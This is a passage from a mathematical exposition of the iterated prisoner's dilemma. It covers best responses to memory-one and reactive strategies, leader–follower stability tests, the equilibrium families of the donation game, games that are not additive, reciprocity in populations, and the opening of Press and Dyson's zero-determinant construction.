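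Suppose Y repeats the cycle C, C, D against a co-player who uses the reactive strategy (0.9, 0.3). Y needs to remember two rounds to do this, because it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after cooperating. With Y's move listed first, 40% of rounds end in CC, 26.7% in CD, 30% in DC and 3.3% in DD. Y cooperates again after a quarter of the CC rounds and seven eighths of the CD rounds, and always cooperates after defecting. The memory-one replacement is therefore (0.25, 0.875, 1, 1). With either strategy, Y averages 2.73 and the co-player 2.57.

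Press and Dyson use the same averaging for a player who changes the four probabilities from move to move. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) extend the result to discounted payoffs in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*.

The replacement depends on the co-player, however. Against someone who always cooperates, the cycle C, C, D earns 3.67 per round, but the memory-one strategy (0.25, 0.875, 1, 1) earns 3.86. Press and Dyson point out that Y has to play or simulate the match before calculating the right replacement. Their claim that longer memory "will not give Y any advantage" therefore holds for a match against one given strategy, but not for a population in which Y meets several.

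Suppose half the population uses (0.9, 0.1) and the other half cooperates at random with probability 1/2. The best response to the first group is to always cooperate, which earns 2.7, and the best response to the second is to always defect, which earns 3. A player who remembers the whole match can work out which group the co-player belongs to and earn an average arbitrarily close to 2.85. A memory-one player has to use the same four probabilities against both groups. Always defecting averages 2.2 and always cooperating 2.1. Mixed responses can do better, but the player's ratio of cooperation to defection against one group can be at most nine times the ratio against the other, so no memory-one strategy cooperates almost always with one group and almost never with the other.

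Simulations also suggest that longer memory helps against a mix of opponents. Glynatsi and Knight found that optimised strategies with longer memory could outperform memory-one strategies against several opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies, and players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player settings. Some of the strategies they trained evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence by which copies recognise each other.

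None of this affects the search for symmetric Nash equilibria. There the deviator faces a single known strategy, p, so memory-one deviators are enough.

### Why some best response is deterministic

In the Markov decision process that a player faces against a fixed memory-one strategy, let V(o) be the highest discounted payoff that the player can get from the next round on if the last outcome was o, and let y be the co-player's probability of cooperating after o. Then V(o) is the larger of two numbers:

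cooperate: y [(1 − δ)R + δV(CC)] + (1 − y) [(1 − δ)S + δV(CD)]
defect: y [(1 − δ)T + δV(DC)] + (1 − y) [(1 − δ)P + δV(DD)].

A player who randomises gets a weighted average of the two numbers, which can't exceed the larger one. So the player loses nothing by always choosing the move with the larger number. Neither number depends on rounds before the previous one, so this rule is a deterministic memory-one strategy.

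Levínský, Neyman and Zelený prove a more general result in *Should I Remember More Than You?*. If a co-player's strategy uses only certain information about the history, some best response is deterministic and uses only the same information. If that information takes finitely many values, a single such strategy is a best response for every discount factor close enough to 1, and also for long-run average payoffs. The theorem covers deviators whose running average payoff does not converge, because it compares the lowest value that the best response's average approaches with the highest value that the deviator's average approaches.

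The theorem's only condition is what Levínský and colleagues call recursiveness, which means that a player can update the information using only its previous value and the latest round. The last outcome meets this condition trivially. In their counterexample without recursiveness, player 2 receives 1 in round 2 for having chosen action 1 in round 1, and 1 in round 4 for having chosen action 2 in round 3. Player 1's information takes only two values and is the same just before rounds 1 and 3. If player 2 used only this information, they would have to choose action 1 with the same probability x in both rounds, and their expected discounted payoff would be δx + δ³(1 − x). A player who could tell the rounds apart would get δ + δ³.

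For memory-one deviators, the same conclusion follows from the slope of the payoff in each probability. Because the sign of that slope doesn't depend on the probability's current value, a player can move one probability to 0 or 1 without loss, then the next, until all of them are 0 or 1. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) proves it this way, and also shows that a deterministic best response may not exist when a player must use one strategy against several opponents. The paper's further conclusion that a player who keeps improving will always reach the best response doesn't follow, because the best value for one probability may depend on the others. Against the co-player described earlier, for example, always cooperating beats always defecting, but no small change to always defecting raises the payoff.

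### Thirty-two deviators, or eleven

A deterministic memory-one strategy consists of a first move and four responses, so there are 2⁵ = 32 of them. A memory-one strategy is a Nash equilibrium against itself exactly when none of the 32 earns more against it than the strategy earns against itself.

The list becomes shorter if payoffs are long-run averages and all four of the co-player's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The first move then usually has no effect, which leaves 16 strategies. Wang and Lin show that five of these are redundant:

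- (1, 1, 0, 0) repeats the player's first move forever, so it amounts to always cooperating or always defecting.
- (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) eventually lead to permanent defection.
- (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) eventually lead to permanent cooperation.

Eleven strategies remain. Among them are always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and the alternating strategy (0, 0, 1, 1).

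In *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, McAvoy and Nowak derive the same eleven strategies geometrically. They plot the two players' payoffs as a point in the plane. The points that a deviator can reach against a fixed strategy fill a polygon, whose corners are always among the points produced by the eleven strategies. In one of their examples, only six of the eleven produce corners, but each is needed for some game and co-player.

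These equivalences can fail if some of the co-player's probabilities are 0 or 1. For example, against tit-for-tat, a grim player cooperates forever if both open with cooperation, while a player who always defects ends up in mutual defection. Most cooperative equilibria have p_CC = 1, so the first move needs attention there.

### Letting the deviator see the co-player's move

LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, reduce the number of deviators that have to be checked by giving the deviator an advantage. In each round, the co-player (the *leader*) moves first, and the deviator (the *follower*) sees that move before choosing. A pair of strategies is *leader–follower stable* if neither player could gain by becoming the follower while the other keeps the original strategy.

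The follower's problem is simpler than a deviator's in simultaneous play, because the follower sees the co-player's move instead of having to predict it from the last outcome. The follower's reply completes the outcome of the round, and this outcome alone determines how likely the leader is to cooperate next, so nothing from earlier rounds is useful. The decision problem therefore has only two states (the leader has just cooperated or just defected) with two possible replies in each. This gives 2² = 4 deterministic rules, and one of them must be a best response.

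With long-run averages, the payoffs of the four rules are easy to calculate. Let p be the leader's strategy and y the leader's resulting rate of cooperation.

| Follower's rule | Outcomes, leader's move first | y | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | CC, DC | p_DC / (1 − p_CC + p_DC) | yR + (1 − y)S |
| Always defect | CD, DD | p_DD / (1 − p_CD + p_DD) | yT + (1 − y)P |
| Copy the leader | CC, DD | p_DD / (1 − p_CC + p_DD) | yR + (1 − y)P |
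| Do the opposite | CD, DC | p_DC / (1 − p_CD + p_DC) | yT + (1 − y)S |

If a denominator is zero, the leader's first move determines y.

The strategy (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) fails the sign test. Suppose that both players open with cooperation. If both use this strategy, each earns 3. A follower who always cooperates or copies the leader also earns 3. Always defecting earns 25/9, or about 2.78, and doing the opposite of the leader earns 0, because the leader soon defects forever. None of these followers earns more than 3, which confirms that the strategy is a Nash equilibrium. If the last entry is 0.6 instead, the strategy is not an equilibrium, because always defecting is profitable, as already found.

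Passing this test is sufficient for Nash equilibrium. An ordinary deviator is equivalent to a follower who ignores the leader's current move, so if no follower gains, no ordinary deviator does.

The reduction in strategies to check grows quickly with memory. There are 2²¹ (about two million) deterministic strategies with two-round memory, counting different opening moves separately. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal prove that checking 1,024 followers is enough to decide whether a pair of strategies with two-round memory is leader–follower stable.

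### When the test is also necessary

The test can be too strict only if the equilibrium strategy randomises, as generous tit-for-tat does after a defection. In simultaneous play, nobody can copy or oppose a random move without seeing it, so an equilibrium could fail the test just because followers have an unrealistic advantage. If the strategy is deterministic, followers have no such advantage, because a deviator can already predict every move from the history.

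LaPorte, Pracher and Pal prove that letting a deviator see the other player's move before choosing also makes no difference for the main memory-one equilibria. If a strategy has p_CC = 1 and its players open with cooperation, a follower who always cooperates or copies the leader keeps both players cooperating. A deviator who moves simultaneously can also always defect, so the ordinary check already covers that case. The only new deviation to check is a follower who does the opposite of the leader.

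An ordinary deviator can come close to doing the opposite by waiting. The deviator opens with defection, cooperates until a round ends in mutual cooperation, and then defects in the next round, when the co-player is certain to cooperate. This is the memory-one strategy (0, 1, 1, 1). The match runs as it would if the deviator did the opposite, except for one additional round of mutual cooperation before every defection after the first. Each additional round gives the deviator R, the same as steady cooperation, so it brings the deviator's average closer to R but can't move it from above R to below. The ordinary deviator therefore gains exactly when the follower does.

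Generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability g after a defection, is not an equilibrium at g = 1/2 under the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Always defecting against it earns 3 per round, the same as cooperating, but the memory-one strategy (0, 1, 1, 1) earns 3.2. A player who could see each of its moves in advance and do the opposite would earn 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. At g = 1/3, even that player would earn exactly 3, so no deviation gains.

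Similar arguments apply when both players always defect, when play alternates between CD and DC or between CC and DD, and when one player always cooperates while the other always defects. The resulting inequalities identify the main classes of memory-one equilibria. The proof covers pairs whose players have the same four response probabilities, though possibly different first moves, and whose play is periodic from the first round, but not pairs that settle into a pattern only later. Equalizers, which usually randomise even in equilibrium, also pass the test, because an equalizer fixes a follower's payoff too.

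### Equilibria that the test rejects

With three actions, a memory-one equilibrium can fail the test. In an example from LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, the actions are C, D and E. Each player earns 10 if both choose C or both choose D, and loses 20 if one chooses C and the other D. Each loses 1 if exactly one player chooses E, and gets 0 if both do. Suppose both players choose E in the first round and after EE, and otherwise choose C or D with about equal probability. They then choose E forever and earn 0. If one of them deviates, the other never chooses E again. The deviator then gets −1 per round by choosing E, or about −5 on average by choosing C or D. Both are worse than 0, so the pair is in equilibrium. But a follower who chooses D in the first round and matches the leader's move from then on earns 10 in every later round.

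The same thing can happen with two actions and a two-round memory. In a Snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 2.5 and P = 1, suppose each player cooperates if nobody has defected in the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperates with probability 3/7. At that probability, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 19/7, or about 2.71. A player who defects once gains 2 immediately. Even if the deviator cooperates from then on, the players take 7.8 rounds on average to produce the two rounds of mutual cooperation that restore the original pattern. The deviator loses 0.29 in each of those rounds, or 2.2 in total, and so ends up worse off if the players are patient enough. But a follower who defects once and then always plays the opposite of the other player's current move earns an average of 25/7 per round, or about 3.57, and prevents mutual cooperation from returning.

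LaPorte, Pracher and Pal also mention a cooperative equilibrium that followers can exploit, in the donation game with a three-round memory. So for longer memories or more actions, any pair that passes the test is still an equilibrium, but a pair that fails may also be one when the players move simultaneously.

### Testing a reactive strategy

Levínský and colleagues' theorem shortens the list of deviations to check whenever the co-player uses only part of the last outcome. A reactive co-player looks only at the deviator's last move, so at least one best response also depends only on that move, which makes it a self-reactive strategy.

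When payoffs are long-run averages, the only deviations from a reactive strategy that have to be checked are always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two. A reactive co-player's probability of cooperating depends only on the deviator's previous move, so the deviator's expected payoff in a round depends only on the deviator's moves in that round and the one before. Those two moves can be CC, DD, CD or DC. A switch from C to D must be followed by a switch back before it can happen again, so CD and DC are equally frequent in the long run. Every deviator's average payoff is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs from the three simple deviations, and cannot exceed the highest of them.

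Against (0.9, 0.3), a player who alternates gets 0.9 on average when cooperating and 4.6 when defecting, or 2.75 per round. Always cooperating earns 2.7 and always defecting earns 2.2, so alternating is the best response. The cycle C, C, D earns 2.73 because it combines alternation with one repeated cooperation. The slopes alone are not enough to find this deviation, because all four are positive when (0.9, 0.3) plays itself, even though a player who alternates defects after every round of cooperation.

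*Best Responses in Repeated Games with Conditional Strategies* (Lesigang, 2025) derives the three deviators by drawing a player's recent moves as points in a graph. A deterministic self-reactive player eventually repeats a closed loop in this graph, and only that loop affects the long-run payoff. With one round of memory, the eight deterministic strategies (counting the first move) lead to three loops. With two rounds, 64 strategies lead to six loops, and with three rounds, 2,048 strategies lead to 19.

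Testing a reactive strategy only against other reactive strategies can make it look like a Nash equilibrium when it isn't. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues give an example in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Their player looks at the co-player's last two moves and cooperates with probability 1 if both were cooperative, 0.85 if one was, and 0 if neither was. This strategy earns 2 against itself, and no other strategy that looks only at the co-player's last two moves does better against it, but a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.05 against it.

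*Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) shows that in additive games, alternating between cooperation and defection against a co-player who looks back only one round earns exactly the average of always cooperating and always defecting. Alternation therefore does not have to be checked separately.

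## Reactive strategies and the single slope that decides equilibrium

In the donation game, a player's long-run payoff against a reactive co-player depends only on how often the player cooperates. The payoff is linear in that frequency, with slope br − c, where r = p_C − p_D is the co-player's reciprocity. The sign of this slope determines the best response, and the reactive strategies that are best responses to themselves fall into three families. The examples use b = 3 and c = 1, so T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

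### The payoff from cooperating more often

Suppose the co-player uses (p_C, p_D) and the deviator cooperates in a share x of all rounds. The co-player cooperates with probability p_C after each cooperation and with probability p_D after each defection, so the co-player's long-run rate of cooperation is

p_C x + p_D (1 − x) = p_D + rx.

The deviator receives b whenever the co-player cooperates and pays c for each cooperation of their own. The deviator's average payoff is therefore

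b(p_D + rx) − cx = b p_D + (br − c)x.

Each extra act of cooperation costs c and raises the probability that the co-player cooperates in the next round by r, which is worth br. The deviator's long-run payoff therefore depends only on how often it cooperates. A player who remembers every round and cooperates in half of them earns as much as one who tosses a coin. Even if the share of cooperation never converges, the running average of the payoff stays close to the line, so the formula also covers deviators who have no long-run average.

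| Co-player | r | br − c | Always defect | Cooperate half the time | Always cooperate | Co-player's strategy against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The strategy (0.9, 0.3) is not an equilibrium, because it earns 1.5 against itself while always cooperating earns 1.7 against it. Two players who both use (0.6, 0.4) cooperate half the time and earn 1 each, but this is not an equilibrium either, because always defecting earns 1.2 against (0.6, 0.4). Two players who both use (2/3, 1/3) also cooperate half the time and earn 1 each. This is an equilibrium, because every strategy earns exactly 1 against (2/3, 1/3).

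The reactive player's own payoff, bx − c(p_D + rx), is also linear in x, so the two players' payoffs satisfy a fixed linear equation whatever the deviator does. This property defines zero-determinant strategies, and *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) proves that every reactive strategy in the donation game has it.

### Three families of equilibria

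A strategy is a best response to itself if its rate of cooperation against itself is a value of x at which the line is highest.

If r is above c/b, the line rises and the only best response is to cooperate in all but a negligible share of rounds. Two players with the same reactive strategy cooperate this often only if p_C = 1, since otherwise defections keep occurring. With p_C = 1, r equals 1 − p_D, so r > c/b means p_D < 1 − c/b.

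If r is below c/b, the line slopes downward and the best response is to defect. Two players with the same strategy end up defecting only if p_D = 0. In that case r = p_C, so p_C must also be below c/b.

If r equals c/b, the line is flat and the strategy is an equalizer. Every deviator earns b p_D, which is also what the strategy earns against itself, so any strategy with this reciprocity is an equilibrium.

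Including the boundary cases, the symmetric equilibria are

- p_C = 1 with p_D ≤ 1 − c/b,
- p_D = 0 with p_C ≤ c/b,
- p_C − p_D = c/b.

In the square of reactive strategies, the first family is part of the edge where p_C = 1 and the second is part of the edge where p_D = 0. The equalizers form a line between these edges. With b = 3 and c = 1, the line runs from (1/3, 0), where two players who both use the strategy earn nothing, to (1, 2/3), where they earn 2 each. The upper end is generous tit-for-tat as Baek and colleagues define it. A player with this strategy forgives defection as often as an equilibrium allows, and at that rate the co-player loses nothing by defecting.

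The first family is what Glynatsi and colleagues call *partner strategies*. A player using one never defects first, and the co-player can't do better than to cooperate fully. Raising p_C from 0.9 to 1 turns (0.9, 0.3) into a partner strategy. Also raising p_D to 0.8 would not, because always defecting against (1, 0.8) earns 2.4, more than full cooperation earns.

If the co-player remembers more rounds, the required response to a defection stays the same size but can be spread over those rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues consider players who count how often the co-player cooperated in the last n rounds. In the donation game, such a strategy is a partner if it cooperates with certainty after n cooperations and with probability at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b) after k defections. Each defection stays in the count for n rounds and lowers this limit by c/(nb) in each of them, or c/b in total. For n = 2 and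 c/b = 1/3, the limits are 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. The two-round strategy that alternation exploited earlier cooperated with probability 0.85 after one defection, slightly above the limit of 5/6.

### Tit-for-tat and the opening move

For most of these equilibria, the first move has no effect on long-run payoffs. If p_C = 1 and p_D is positive, two players who start by defecting eventually cooperate forever. If p_D = 0 and p_C is below 1, they eventually stop cooperating however they start.

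Tit-for-tat, (1, 0), is the exception, because the effect of its opening moves never fades. If two tit-for-tat players each cooperate on the first move with probability p₀, their expected payoff is 2p₀, while a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 2. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium only if p₀ = 1.

With discounting, the first move matters for the other strategies too. Let y₀ be the probability that the co-player cooperates in the first round, and let x be the deviator's discounted share of cooperation. The deviator's payoff is then

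b[(1 − δ)y₀ + δp_D] + (bδr − c)x.

With discounting, the relationship is still linear, but the reward for cooperating comes a round later, so the threshold for r rises from c/b to c/(bδ). *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives the corresponding limit on forgiveness, p_D ≤ 1 − c/(bδ). At δ = 0.9 this limit is about 0.63, compared with 0.67 for long-run averages. Players who use (1, 0.5) at this discount factor are in equilibrium if they open with cooperation, but not if they open with defection, because either player would then gain by cooperating from the start.

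### Two slopes and an echo

The line gives the effect of cooperating more often, but a reactive player chooses p_C and p_D, not x. Raising either probability also changes how the co-player behaves, and the player then responds to that change.

Let the player use (p_C, p_D) with reciprocity r, and let the co-player use (p′_C, p′_D) with reciprocity r′. Their long-run rates of cooperation x and y satisfy

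x = p_D + ry and y = p′_D + r′x.

*Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) draws these equations as two straight lines, one for each player's response to the other. The lines cross at the long-run rates. If both players use (0.9, 0.3), the lines cross at x = y = 0.75.

Suppose the player raises p_C by a small amount h. The co-player has just cooperated in a share y of rounds, so the direct effect is to raise x by hy. This raises y by r′hy, which raises x again by rr′hy, and so on. The total is hy(1 + rr′ + (rr′)² + …), or hy/(1 − rr′). A change in p_D works the same way, except that it applies after the co-player's defections, which are a share 1 − y of rounds. Multiplying by the slope of the line gives

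slope for p_C = y(br′ − c)/(1 − rr′)

slope for p_D = (1 − y)(br′ − c)/(1 − rr′).

Fujimoto and Kaneko derive a version for the general prisoner's dilemma that reduces to this one in the donation game. If both players use the same strategy, then y = x and r′ = r, so the slopes are x(br − c)/(1 − r²) and (1 − x)(br − c)/(1 − r²).

The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the echo of a single move. Suppose both players use (0.9, 0.3) and one of them cooperates once where they would otherwise have defected. This costs them 1. The co-player is then 0.6 more likely to cooperate in the next round, which is worth 1.8, so the net gain is 0.8. In the round after that, the first player is 0.36 more likely to cooperate in return, which repeats the whole exchange at 36% of its original size. Two rounds later it repeats at 13%. The gains add up to

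0.8 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.1296 + …) = 0.8/(1 − 0.36) = 1.25.

This quantity, the continuation advantage, is the same after all four outcomes in the donation game because the cost of cooperating does not depend on what the co-player is about to do. Each player cooperates in 75% of rounds, so the slope for p_C is 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.9375 and the slope for p_D is 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125. If one player raises p_C from 0.9 to 0.91, their payoff rises from 1.5 to about 1.509.

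The echo makes the slopes steeper but cannot reverse them, since 1 − r² is positive unless r is 1 or −1. Both slopes therefore have the sign of br − c, or are zero because the relevant information never occurs. This makes the slope test more reliable than it is for memory-one strategies in general. The test requires br ≥ c when p_C = 1 and p_D < 1, br ≤ c when p_D = 0 and p_C < 1, and br = c when both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. These are the three families, and no other reactive strategy passes. Except for tit-for-tat, where the payoff can jump, a reactive strategy in the donation game is an equilibrium whenever no small change to p_C or p_D improves on it.

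### More than two actions

In June 2026 Lesigang and colleagues extended the result for long-run averages to additive games with any finite number of actions. A reactive strategy now specifies, for each action of the co-player, a probability for each possible reply. The theorem concerns the set of actions that players use when they all follow the strategy. A reactive strategy is a symmetric Nash equilibrium exactly when there is a non-empty set of actions for which four conditions hold:

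1. After any action in the set, the strategy never prescribes an action outside it.
2. If the long-run pattern of play depends on the opening moves, the opening moves lead to a pattern that stays in the set.
3. Always playing one action from the set earns the same against the strategy as always playing any other action from it.
4. Always playing an action outside the set earns no more.

With two actions, the possible sets are {C}, {D} and {C, D}, which give the cooperative equilibria, the defecting equilibria and the equalizers, respectively. The second condition rules out tit-for-tat with a defecting first move. If several sets satisfy the conditions, Lesigang and colleagues assign the equilibrium to the smallest set, so (1, 1 − c/b) counts as cooperative even though it is also an equalizer.

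The proof avoids the hardest part of the calculation, finding what a strategy earns against itself. With m actions, each round has m² possible outcomes, so finding the stationary distribution directly requires an m² × m² transition matrix. The proof instead replaces an arbitrary deviator with a player who chooses actions at random, independently of the past, with the same frequencies as the deviator. A reactive co-player's action frequencies don't change, because they depend only on how often the deviator chose each action. In an additive game, neither player's payoff changes either. The random player's payoff is the average of the payoffs from always playing each action, weighted by how often the player chooses it.

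Players who follow the strategy themselves are no different. If w_a is the share of rounds in which such a player chooses action a, then

payoff against itself = Σ w_a × (payoff from always playing a).

Constantly playing some single action is always a best response in these games, so the strategy is an equilibrium only if this average equals its largest term. That requires all the weight to be on terms tied for the largest. Every action the strategy uses must therefore earn the same payoff when played constantly, and no other action may earn more. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities in the reply probabilities, and checking them does not require the weights w_a. When they hold, a deviator who uses only actions the strategy uses, in any order and with any amount of memory, earns the same as the strategy itself.

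Lesigang and colleagues apply this to a donation game with a third action, moderation (M), which provides a smaller benefit at a smaller cost. Suppose cooperation gives the co-player 3 at a cost of 1, as before, and moderation gives 2 at a cost of 0.5. Let B_C be the average benefit the co-player provides after the player cooperates, and define B_M and B_D in the same way. For example, if the co-player replies to moderation by cooperating or moderating with equal probability, B_M is 2.5. Constant cooperation earns B_C − 1, constant moderation earns B_M − 0.5, and constant defection earns B_D. The theorem gives seven classes of equilibrium.

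| Actions in use | Replies to these actions | Conditions on the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| C | always C | B_M ≤ 2.5 and B_D ≤ 2 |
| M | always M | B_C ≤ 2.5 and B_D ≤ 1.5 |
| D | always D | B_C ≤ 1 and B_M ≤ 0.5 |
| C and M | only C or M | B_C − 1 = B_M − 0.5 ≥ B_D |
| C and D | only C or D | B_C − 1 = B_D ≥ B_M − 0.5 |
| M and D | only M or D | B_M − 0.5 = B_D ≥ B_C − 1 |
| C, M and D | any | B_C − 1 = B_M − 0.5 = B_D |

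One reactive strategy is to always cooperate after the co-player cooperates, always defect after the co-player defects, and after the co-player moderates, cooperate 90% of the time and otherwise defect. Always defecting against this strategy earns nothing, but B_M is 2.7, so always moderating earns 2.2, more than the 2 from full cooperation. The strategy is therefore not an equilibrium, because its players punish defection severely but moderation hardly at all. Players who always copy the co-player's last action satisfy the conditions for full cooperation if they open with cooperation. If they open with moderation, they keep moderating and earn 1.5, whereas a player who always cooperates against them earns 2.

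If the third action harms the co-player instead of helping, it becomes costly punishment. Suppose it lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the co-player's by 2. A cooperative equilibrium still requires B_D to be at most 2, but players can now lower B_D below zero by punishing. If they punish whenever they don't forgive, they can forgive up to 80% of defections, compared with two thirds without punishment. Constant mutual punishment can never be an equilibrium, because a player who switches to always defecting is at worst still punished in every round and no longer loses 0.5 by punishing.

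The class of equilibria that use k of the m available actions has at most (k − 1)² + (m − k)(m − 1) free parameters. With two actions, this is 1 whether one or both are in use, which matches the two edges and the slanted line. With three actions, it is 4 if one or all three are in use and 3 if two are, compared with 6 for reactive strategies in general.

### When the game is not additive

Evolutionary game theorists call additivity "equal gains from switching", as Lesigang and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma it means that R + P = T + S. The usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 don't satisfy this, since R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, so the order of the deviator's moves matters too.

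Let s be the share of rounds in which the deviator switches from defection to cooperation. The deviator cooperates in a share x of rounds, having defected just before in a share s and cooperated just before in a share x − s. Both players therefore cooperate in a share p_C(x − s) + p_D s of rounds, which equals p_C x − rs. Working out the other three outcomes in the same way gives the deviator's payoff as

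x π_C + (1 − x) π_D + r(T + S − R − P)s,

where π_C and π_D are the payoffs from always cooperating and always defecting. The last term disappears if the game is additive. If T + S exceeds R + P and the co-player's reciprocity is positive, frequent switching raises the payoff. If T + S is smaller, switching lowers it.

Against (0.9, 0.3) with the usual payoffs, the formula is 2.7x + 2.2(1 − x) + 0.6s. A player who alternates has x = s = 1/2 and earns 2.75. A player who cooperates at random half the time switches to cooperation in only a quarter of rounds and earns 2.6. If a player cooperates independently with probability x each round, then s = x(1 − x) and the payoff is 2.2 + 1.1x − 0.6x². This peaks at 2.704 when x is about 0.92, which is below the 2.75 from alternating.

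Since s can't be larger than x or 1 − x, the possible pairs (x, s) form a triangle. Its corners are the three deviations already known to suffice for testing a reactive strategy: always defecting, always cooperating and alternating. The payoff is linear in x and s. If opening moves have no lasting effect, two players with the same reactive strategy have s = x(1 − x). When x is strictly between 0 and 1, this point lies inside the triangle, so the strategy can be a best response to itself only if all three corners give the same payoff. In a game that is not additive, equal payoffs would require r = 0, but then the co-player ignores the deviator's moves and defecting is strictly better. The entire line of reactive equalizers therefore disappears when R + P differs from T + S, however small the difference.

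The cooperative and defecting equilibria survive, but two deviations now limit each of them.

| Deviation | Limit on p_D if p_C = 1 | Limit on p_C if p_D = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant play | (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2 | (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3 |
| Alternating | 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3 | (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |

The numbers are for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the smaller limit in each column applies. Generous tit-for-tat sets p_D to the smaller of its two limits. In the donation game, the limits in each column reduce to a single value, either 1 − c/b or c/b. For strategies that depend on the previous two rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues find that two inequalities are enough in the donation game but that the general prisoner's dilemma requires more.

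Without additivity, checking only the slopes for p_C and p_D can miss profitable deviations. Fujimoto and Kaneko's condition for stable cooperation under gradual learning is p_D ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Above this limit, alternating between cooperation and defection earns more than always cooperating. The slope test gives the same limit because a small reduction in p_C produces occasional isolated defections, and alternating repeats such a defection as often as possible. With R raised to 4.5 and the other payoffs unchanged, this limit is 0.889, but always defecting already earns more than cooperating once p_D exceeds 0.875. A strategy with p_C = 1 and p_D = 0.88 therefore passes the slope test, although always defecting against it earns 4.52 instead of 4.5.

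For the usual payoffs, both slopes are also zero at some strategies with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. One is p_C = 23/26 and p_D = 9/26, or about (0.885, 0.346). It earns 2.69 against itself, and no other reactive strategy earns more against it. Alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2.79 against it, but a reactive player can't alternate against this co-player, because that requires responding to one's own last move. Fujimoto and Kaneko study players who adjust only p_C and p_D, so such a pair of strategies can be a resting point of their learning process without being a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

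### Reciprocity through other people

Pal and colleagues apply the same test to a model in which players also respond to interactions between others. Members of a population of n meet in random pairs and play the donation game. Each player regards every other player as good or bad and cooperates with those they regard as good. A player who observes someone cooperate regards that person as good with probability p, and a player who observes someone defect does so with probability q. The difference p − q corresponds to r.

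The three forms of reciprocity differ in what players observe and whom they apply it to. Under *direct reciprocity*, players judge someone by how that person has treated them. Under *indirect reciprocity*, they also consider how that person has treated third parties, which they misperceive with probability ε. Under *generalized reciprocity*, players become more willing to help anyone if they have just received help, and less willing if they have just met a defector.

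In each case there is a threshold for p − q. Above it, the best response to a population that uses the strategy is to always cooperate; below it, to always defect. At the threshold, every response earns the same. For direct reciprocity the threshold is c/(bδ), where δ is the probability that a given pair will meet again. For generalized reciprocity it is

[c + cδ(n − 2)] / [bδ + cδ(n − 2)],

which equals the direct threshold if n = 2 and approaches 1 as the population grows.

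With b = 3, c = 1, a population of 50 and δ = 1, the threshold is 1/3 for direct reciprocity and for indirect reciprocity without observation errors. If observers misperceive one action in ten, the threshold for indirect reciprocity rises to about 0.41. For generalized reciprocity it is 49/51, or about 0.96. In a fully cooperative equilibrium, players can therefore forgive up to two thirds of defections under direct reciprocity but only about 4% under generalized reciprocity. Generalized reciprocity allows so little forgiveness because helping someone makes them more likely to help the next people they meet, who in a population of 50 seldom include the original helper.

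## Press and Dyson's determinant and zero-determinant strategies

In the donation game, every reactive strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the examples use from here on, tit-for-tat is the only reactive strategy that does so. A player who also considers their own last move has many more ways to force such a relation. In 2012 William Press, a computational scientist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist, described the memory-one strategies with this property and called them *zero-determinant strategies*. Some of them are Nash equilibria, but the extortionate ones, which drew most of the attention, are not.

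Press discovered zero-determinant strategies because a program of his kept crashing, as he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. The program searched for pairs of memory-one strategies from which neither player would want to depart. It assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own payoff, and it crashed at points where the strategy had no effect. These points all lay on a plane. Press showed the result to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

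### A column that only one player controls

Let player 1 use p and player 2 use q, with transition matrix M. The stationary distribution v satisfies v = vM, so v(M − I) = 0. The entries of v are the long-run shares of the four outcomes, so the sum of the entries in any column of M − I, weighted by these shares, is zero.

The first column of M − I belongs to the outcome CC and the second to CD. Player 1 cooperates in both, so player 2's probabilities cancel when we add the first column to the second. In the row for CD, for example, the sum is

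p_CD q_DC + p_CD (1 − q_DC) − 1 = p_CD − 1.

The whole second column becomes (p_CC − 1, p_CD − 1, p_DC, p_DD), which depends on player 1 alone. Adding the first column to the third, which belongs to DC, leaves a column that depends on player 2 alone. Press and Dyson then replace the fourth column with any four numbers f and take the determinant of the result, D(p, q, f):

| Last outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 (player 1) | Column 3 (player 2) | Column 4 |
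|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | f_CC |
| CD | p_CD q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | f_CD |
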